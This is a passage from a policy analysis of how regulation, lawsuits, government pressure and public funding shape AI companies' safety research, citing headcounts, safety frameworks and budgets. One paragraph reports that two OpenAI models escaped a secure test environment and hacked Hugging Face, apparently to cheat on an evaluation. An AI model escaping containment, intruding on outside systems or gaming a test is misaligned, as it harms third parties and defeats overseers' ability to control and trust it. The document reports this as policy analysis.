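A more serious problem for studying the effect of policy is that the list gives each organisation only a single staff figure and its founding year. The growth curve therefore appears to reflect new organisations opening. If OpenAI halved or doubled its safety team, the curve would not show the change in the year it happened.

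One commenter noticed that growth seemed to level off in 2025, which someone might attribute to deregulation. The estimate's author replied that the data ended in September and omitted organisations that would open later in the year.

By this estimate, Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These 90 people are about 15 percent of the field's 620 active technical staff, so most of the field works for organisations that never had reporting duties under Biden's order. Repealing those duties could not directly free any time for staff at these organisations, but it could affect them indirectly, for example if companies stopped paying outside evaluators to test their models.

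### The missing headcounts

Olson counts about 370 safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, more than four times the 85 in the field-wide estimate. Hiring in the six months between the two counts could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from different definitions, and this is clearest at OpenAI.

| Date | Estimated safety staff at OpenAI | Work covered |
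|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 30 | AGI safety, according to Kokotajlo |
| August 2024 | About 16 | The same group |
| September 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety, judged from public information |
| March 2026 | About 200 | "Safety", without a published definition |

The counts of OpenAI's safety staff may cover different groups of people, which could explain most or all of the apparent twelvefold growth after August 2024. Nearly all of that apparent growth came after deregulation. The apparent stability between 2024 and 2025 is also unreliable, because Kokotajlo's group and the 15 technical staff may overlap only partly.

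The Future of Life Institute tried to get comparable numbers in the survey for its July 2026 Index. It asked each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and research engineers, counting each person once. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters and jailbreak prevention, from longer-term research. Complete answers would have filled most of the gaps in Olson's count.

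Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting more than ten technical staff in its Safety Center. It described their work as preventing jailbreaks and building filters and other controls. That work is product safety under the institute's distinction, so the only published headcount doesn't measure safety research.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without saying how many people were on them. The published results include no answer to this question from Google DeepMind, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not complete the survey. The Index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with Mentat's figure of two or three people.

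Companies may have ordinary reasons to withhold the number of people who work on safety. A precise headcount could help competitors recruit, and people who divide their time between safety and capabilities are hard to classify. But companies already know who belongs to each team. If they published each safety team's year-end headcount since 2022, along with the size of their research staff, outsiders could compare the trend before and after January 2025 without agreeing on a single definition of safety.

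## How companies responded to new rules, lawsuits and government pressure

Companies often give reasons when they publish a policy or drop a promise. These events can therefore be better evidence of why a company changed its safety work than counts of papers and staff, which rarely show the cause. Companies have so far responded to new requirements in California and the European Union mainly by writing compliance documents. Of the two clearest cases of new safety work, one followed a commitment in Anthropic's voluntary policy and the other followed a security failure at OpenAI.

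### What SB 53 and the EU code require

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It centres on the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

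With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of such risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

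California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers choose their own danger thresholds and tests, so a company can comply by describing methods it already uses. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and concluded that it provides only "disclosure of intent".

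The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety chapter must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it puts a model on the EU market. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, including its estimate of when it will build a model that reaches the next level of risk. *Regulating AI Agents* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

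The code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring research. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, and according to one of the code's recitals (opening statements of purpose), the chapter should encourage developers to advance the state of the art in safety. But the recital doesn't specify how much research to do, and a company can keep up with the state of the art by adopting methods that a rival or a university invented. A developer that invents a stricter test may even raise the standard it must meet. The recital's one reward is recognition for a company that finds a more efficient method and can demonstrate equal or better results.

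### Fuller frameworks, mostly from existing practice

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. Much of the framework described what the company already did, as Anthropic had said when it endorsed the bill. The announcement mentions no new research project or hire.

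OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. The company kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind had expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models. The institute's reviewers thought enforcement was weak. Few thresholds were numerical, OpenAI's leadership could override its own safety advisers, and xAI had not said who would decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

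The table sets the institute's grades for safety frameworks beside the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Company | Signed the EU code's safety chapter | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | No | Yes | C− |
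| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Z.ai | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

Signing the EU code of practice did not reliably predict what a company published. Meta published a more detailed framework without signing, while Mistral signed but published no framework. Meta still has duties under the AI Act and SB 53, so the law may partly explain its improvement. Mistral's signature may have changed little because the code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules for new models until 2026, and cannot enforce them for existing models until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

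Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one framework for regulators and a voluntary one for their own, more ambitious aims. If California repealed SB 53, they could stop updating the first and keep the second. Repeal would free some compliance staff without directly affecting the research behind the voluntary framework. It would also remove the legal penalty for breaking a published promise.

That penalty may discourage companies from promising much. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said the model had reached "high" cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous".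 Three months later, OpenAI named the new Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the California law. It did not connect that decision to the complaint, but a separate legal document limits what the company can be accused of breaking.

Changes to frameworks are also hard to follow. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks to measure how much the developers change them without saying so. It criticizes both laws for accepting only a copy of each revised document. That criticism is slightly harsh, because SB 53 requires developers to justify any material change within 30 days, and the EU code asks for a log of what changed and why. However, the log goes to the AI Office, so the public may never see it.

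### Looking for research prompted by a law

The EU code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but the methods for assessing it are immature. The requirement is therefore a useful test of whether a legal duty can lead to new research. If the duty worked as its drafters hoped, companies would have had to develop better methods.

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and said it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It set no capability levels for manipulation, though it set three for weapons and cyberattacks. It argued that monitoring how people use a released model would often work better than testing the model beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on what many accounts do together. But ten months after the code appeared, the duty had led OpenAI to identify a gap in its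 methods and not yet to fill it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a model's attempts to manipulate people on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. It measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and whether it changed their beliefs or behaviour, and found that more frequent attempts did not necessarily have more effect. A company that counted only manipulative messages could therefore misjudge the danger. The code is meant to encourage new research of this kind, and the paper was published eight months after it. However, companies were already publishing research on persuasion before the code existed, so the timing is weak evidence that the code led to the paper.

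Frameworks could also encourage research indirectly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that when every company's framework has the same gap, it is probably because nobody has developed a good method, and researchers can then work on one. By this reasoning, even a rule that produces only documents could help universities and funders choose projects, though the benefit would not show up in the companies' budgets.

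OpenAI changed its practices more after an accident. In July 2026, two of its models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Less than a month later, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and the company paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. It said the new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute", and had delayed its frontier research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

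Much of that was security engineering, but it shows how much a company will do when its own systems fail. OpenAI accepted delays to its main business that no regulator had ordered, and they probably cost it far more than its compliance work does.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect the models better throughout development. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the same controls. He added that the controls might also be necessary. The request also fits the race models, because a company that has already paid for a precaution gains if its rivals must pay too.

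### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, although no law required it to. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic committed to introduce specified safeguards, and to pause development and release if it could not do so.

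The policy seems to have led to research. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to develop more accurate classifiers, which check users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and it had commercial reasons to want classifiers that block harmful requests without annoying ordinary customers. Even so, the company attributed specific technical work to a specific requirement, which it did not do when it announced its framework for SB 53. Its account supports one part of the weakened-incentives claim, that a requirement can make a company do research faster than it otherwise would.

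In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it would eventually need. It also cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which the federal government had put competitiveness ahead of safety.

Anthropic, a leading developer, named the political climate as a reason for weakening a safety commitment, which is unusually direct support for the claim that deregulation weakens incentives for safety. Yet the commitment had begun to loosen before the climate changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy's second version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic adopted that version in October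 2024, before the presidential election and while Biden's order was in force.

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument depends on commercial success providing the money and models for safety research, which is plausible for a company that studies its own most advanced systems. But the argument is hard to test, because a company could use it to justify almost any increase in speed as long as it kept doing some safety research.

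Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about the future. For example, protecting its models against theft by hostile governments went from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

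The revised policy may lead to more research. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals include "moonshot" projects in information security and an automated method of attacking its own safeguards that would outperform hundreds of outside testers. The company calls the goals nonbinding and will grade its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for them. Outsiders could have checked those figures, and the public record contains few figures on safety staff.

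Other companies made similar changes. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", although OpenAI's revision came first.

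By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company has committed to moving first. This is the commitment problem described in the economic models. If the companies mean what they say, a binding rule could restore some of the incentive to invest in safety that competition has removed.

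### The White House Accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The 308-word agreement calls for advanced developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, ABC News reported. It is voluntary and at first gave few details.

On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

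The Accord calls for oversight but barely covers research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, so they could meet the December deadline by assigning the oversight work to an existing team. If they moved researchers into monitoring, they could meet their commitments while doing less research. The clearest change would be at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

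An agreement to use outside auditors would restore a check that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Whether the auditors add to knowledge will depend on how much access they get, whether they can publish their findings, and whether they develop new tests or only confirm that a company followed its own procedures.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability can make companies pay for harm, but it doesn't specify how they should prevent it. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death cases against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' plans to harm themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. By June 2026, OpenAI also faced a suit over a teenager's fatal overdose and another from the state of Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

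Companies changed their products soon after the first lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In October it published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies. In November, Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that several families had sued, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

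Most of this is product safety. Parental controls reduce harm to children but do not help explain why a model agrees with a user in despair. OpenAI's estimate is closer to research because outsiders learned from it how common a danger was. Character.AI also promised to fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to study safety in AI entertainment, so pressure from lawsuits may have led to at least one new commitment to research. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Relying on liability to support research is risky because a company that fails cannot keep funding it.

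Lawsuits may also direct research towards the harms that reach court. One of the institute's reviewers observed that some of the worst harms so far came from models being too agreeable (sycophancy). A company facing damages over suicides has good reason to study sycophancy, but much less reason to study whether a model might one day help someone start a pandemic, because the company can't lose more than it owns, however large the damages.

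Insurers could spread such costs and reward precautions. Suppose an insurer expects claims against a developer to cost $40 million a year, and a new method of detecting dangerous conversations would cut that by a quarter. The insurer could lower the premium by up to $10 million, and the developer would gain if the research behind the method cost less than it saved on premiums. The insurer would need good tests to measure the improvement before offering the discount.

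Several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, have instead asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. An insurer that does not cover a harm has no reason to reward research that would prevent it. But the developer or its customers would then have to pay for accidents themselves, so they would still have some incentive to avoid them.

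### Customers and the Pentagon

Business customers can reward safety too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that companies building frontier models into their products can use assessments of these frameworks to see what liability they might inherit. A bank choosing between two models might pay more for the one that resists jailbreaks and keeps data private. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for interpretability research on future systems, because the benefits of that research would go mostly to other people.

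Customers can also want fewer restrictions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and Anthropic lost the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

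The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, since a supplier might interfere with a system the military depended on. A federal appeals court accepted that argument by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

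The whole contract was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. The designation could cost the company more if defence suppliers stopped using its models. Other developers could also conclude that refusing a government customer is dangerous. They might then drop restrictions on how customers use their models, which would not directly change their research. Several leading developers reversed earlier bans on military use from 2024 to 2026, but this trend began before Anthropic's dispute.

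The security argument bears more directly on safety research. Developers study how to monitor a model after release, correct it and shut off dangerous uses, all of which require them to keep some influence over it. If governments treat that influence as a threat, such research becomes less useful in military products. A developer could respond by studying safeguards that the customer controls, so the designation may redirect research without reducing it. Neither the government nor the courts cited Anthropic's research as a reason for the designation, so any penalty on research would be a side effect.

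### Grants to outside researchers

Companies also fund outside safety research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to create an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. They announced it five days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which did not require such a fund. That December OpenAI launched its own $10 million programme, offering grants of $100,000 to $2 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind higher marks than their rivals on existential safety, partly because the three companies support outside researchers.

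Companies may give money for safety research because they are concerned about the risks, want to improve their reputations or want to find people to hire. Voluntary commitments can also create a need for such research. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the biological-weapons threshold in its policy, it supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, partly because Anthropic had more powerful models by the time the trial finished.

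Each of the two 2023 funds was about as large as a frontier developer's estimated annual compliance costs. The same amount would buy much more research outside a company, where it would pay for 20 university grants of $500,000 each. The claim that deregulation frees resources for safety research would therefore be strongest if companies gave the savings from a repeal to outside researchers, and a public promise to do so would be easy to check.

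## Comparing countries: company safety work and public funding

The European Union is a leader in regulating AI, but its top AI company, Mistral of France, came last in the AI Safety Index of July 2026, and the three highest-scoring companies are American. This ranking reflects differences between companies at least as much as differences between laws, so it is weak evidence that deregulation frees resources for safety research. Public spending follows a different pattern. Britain has no general AI law, but its national AI safety institute has several times the budget of the American one.

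### Grades by home country

The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades into scores, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows each company's overall score and its grades in two of the six domains.

| Company | Home | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
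| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | F | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Google, is American.

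The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, while Europe's average is the score of one company, Mistral. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.0 points apart, more than the roughly 1.5 points between the American average and Mistral. Under the same federal policy, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

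The existential safety domain is the most relevant to research because it contains both of the Index's research indicators. Mistral received an F in that domain, as did Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no papers on the institute's list of safety research, so each region has at least one company with no counted papers.

The grades partly measure openness. The four companies that did not complete the institute's survey have the four lowest scores. These companies may have had little to report, or reviewers may have marked them down because their safety work was not visible. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice.

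Chinese companies' grades also depend on Chinese law. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of China's binding laws, voluntary standards and draft rules so that they would not judge these companies only by whether they publish policies, as Western companies tend to. It concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

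Regulation can therefore raise a company's grade without adding any research. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned their best grade, a C−, for current harms, which covers watermarking, user privacy and how models perform on safety benchmarks. Both did better in this domain than Meta and xAI. This pattern is consistent with Chinese rules improving products without affecting research on extreme risks, but the companies' own engineering choices could also explain it.

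The institute criticised the Chinese companies for leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". This criticism raises the possibility that companies treat safety as the state's job once the state has rules, which neither claim about deregulation covers. However, Meta and xAI, which are based in a country with different rules, received the same F for existential safety, so the grades alone are weak evidence of this effect.

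### Explanations other than regulation

A company's home country is a poor guide to the rules it must follow. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties apply only to the most advanced models, most of which are American, so European law may require more safety work from Anthropic than from Mistral. Comparing the two companies therefore does not compare a regulated company with an unregulated one.

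Money could explain part of the ranking, but company size does not work as a general explanation. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, according to Kraus, in the same year that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. A company with a hundredth of a rival's funding may decide it cannot afford an alignment team. However, Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies, and Z.ai is a start-up with annual expenses of about $624 million, yet their scores differ by 0.01. xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, scored below both.

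Distance from the frontier fits the scores better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and have the three highest scores. Researchers at these companies can study dangerous abilities that weaker models lack, and the companies have more reason to fear an accident. A developer that trails the leaders may reasonably think its models add little danger to what is already on the market. It may also be trying to catch up, and in the models of AI races, the teams that are behind take the most risks.

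The institute's way of choosing companies strengthens this effect. It mainly selects those with the most capable models, but it also includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. American companies therefore had to qualify on capability, while a European company would have been included however far behind it was. Applying the European standard to the United States would have added smaller American developers, which might well have lowered the American average.

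Founders' opinions also matter. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Anthropic has presented itself as safety-focused since its founding.

Those opinions may also have shaped the law, which would reverse the usual direction of cause and effect. France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation. Kraus links the change to Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O was campaigning for lighter rules. If a company's leaders lobby against rules and spend little on safety research, weak rules and low safety spending will appear together even if neither causes the other.

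Mistral is the only European company in the Index, so no statistical method can separate the effect of being European from the effects of Mistral's other characteristics. Following Mistral over time would help a little, but it first received a grade in the July edition. The company rankings therefore give no reason to think that European regulation reduced safety research or produced any.

### The American institute, from AISI to CAISSI

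Governments can also pay for safety research, and their budgets are easier to find than companies'. The United States launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, soon after President Biden signed his order on AI. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It had no power to compel companies, but the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it.

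President Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, which had helped to test AI for danger. In 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also told it to guard against what it called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI.

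The centre's stated mission moved away from safety research. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) gave it five areas of focus:

- the adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- an international environment that favours American AI;
- competition between the United States and China;
- the secure deployment of American AI;
- the protection of American AI from adversaries.

Alignment and interpretability are not among them, but the centre kept its testing role. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked for money to test models for threats involving hacking and chemical or biological weapons, and to examine leading Chinese models. Developing new methods for such tests is safety research, regardless of the office's name, while repeating established tests is closer to inspection.

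Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). Up to $10 million was for CAISI, according to the congressional statement in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. That is about what one frontier developer might spend in a year to comply with AI rules, according to a rough estimate based on published cost figures.

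The administration's budget requests changed direction within a year. For 2026, NIST (2025) proposed to cut its laboratory programmes by about $125 million. For 2027, it asked for an extra $16 million for CAISI, which would bring the centre's funding to $27 million. NIST sought an increase for only one programme, AI, and proposed cutting quantum science and biotechnology by about a third each.

That request would cut the whole agency's budget by 54 percent, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress added for 2026. Without those projects, the cut is 28 percent, based on totals that Gates and Szakal (2026) presented in June in *NIST Budget Update*. They put the request for CAISI at $28 million, apparently because they included an adjustment for inflation.

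The extra money would pay for 34 new positions, including 14 for research scientists, research engineers and AI evaluation specialists. The highest listed salary is $169,279, about 40 percent of the top Anthropic salary in The Future Society's cost estimates, so the government may struggle to compete for scarce specialists.

NIST planned to judge the funding increase by the number of reports on frontier models the centre published. It expected eight in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 with the money, compared with four and then five without it. But by August 2026, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government can still use unpublished tests to inform its decisions, but researchers elsewhere cannot check them or build on them.

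The centre also lost two directors. The government fired the first within days of his starting in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

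On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, in which case the centre's budget would be a misleading measure of how much the public learns about AI safety.

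Congress has shown more interest in the centre than the present budget suggests. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

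An authorisation only limits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. In November it had not agreed on funding for 2027, and a temporary measure was keeping agencies open until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### Science and defence funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research at American universities, including some work on AI safety. The president asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget to $3.9 billion for 2026, less than half its previous level. Congress gave it $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. For 2027, the House proposed $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice,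 Science* (2026).

These totals cover every field, and the foundation could move AI safety funding in the opposite direction from its overall budget, so they do not show whether safety research gained or lost. They do show that academic researchers faced a large threatened cut in 2025 that was unrelated to AI companies' duties. Anyone who attributes a later fall in university safety papers to AI deregulation would first have to rule out the effect of that threat.

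Money for AI is also different from money for AI safety. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the U.S. government made this pledge in July 2026 to expand the use of AI in science, even though total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The pledge might help a chemist who uses AI to search for new materials, but it does not directly fund work on keeping AI under control.

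Defence spending on safety research is even harder to track. The AI Action Plan included a defence research programme, which shows that an administration in favour of lighter rules also saw a need for safety research. But the plan set no budget for the programme, so it is not evidence that this spending rose.

### Britain's institute and the Alignment Project

Britain committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce in early 2023, and the taskforce later became the UK AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Over the same period, ministers kept postponing a general law on AI. The institute has developed without one, and it relies on companies' cooperation for early access to their models.

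The institute's annual budget is about eight times the $10 million that the American centre, CAISI, receives, according to ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, but the figure is approximate because it rests on a journalist's comparison rather than an official account. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NIST had 93 positions in 2026 for all its AI work, of which CAISI was only a part.

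The institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the launch came a week after the White House had called for similar funding. Britain was first to fund the idea, though the American proposal was for a defence programme, while the British fund was open to researchers from many disciplines.

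By the end of its first round, the project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams, according to *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power beyond what most universities can afford, advice from the institute's own alignment researchers, and investment from private funders if their work had commercial uses.

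Applicants had to address one of two problems set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. One was how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them. The other was how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both are safety research, so this money is a cleaner measure of investment in safety research than the budget of either national institute.

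The project also has private and foreign funding. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia also supported the project. The government therefore obtained safety funding from AI companies without requiring them to pay. Some of them might have spent the money on outside research anyway, since OpenAI had already run its own $10 million grant programme in 2023.

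The fund may also be temporary. In March 2026 the institute expected to reopen applications that summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still planned other academic grants. Ministers can reverse a funding decision from one year to the next without the vote in Parliament needed to repeal a law.

When the UK government launched the project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. This economic argument for safety research appeals to governments that want fewer rules as well as to those that want more.

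### Public spending side by side

| Place | Year | Amount | Budget source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fiscal 2025 | $51 million | NIST | All AI work at NIST |
| United States | Fiscal 2026 | $56 million | NIST | All AI work at NIST, including CAISI |
| United States | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress, in Federal Budget IQ | CAISI only |
| United States | Fiscal 2027, requested | $73 million | NIST | All AI work at NIST, including $27 million for CAISI |
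| United Kingdom | 2026 | About £60 million | Calculated from ABC News | The AI Security Institute |
| United Kingdom | First round, launched 2025 | Over £27 million in total | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment Project awards, including private and foreign money |
| European Union | | No confirmed figure | | The AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act |
| Canada | | No confirmed figure | | Its AI safety institute, which also supports the Alignment Project |
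| Japan | | No confirmed figure | | Its AI safety institute |
| China | | No confirmed figure | | State-funded safety research and testing |

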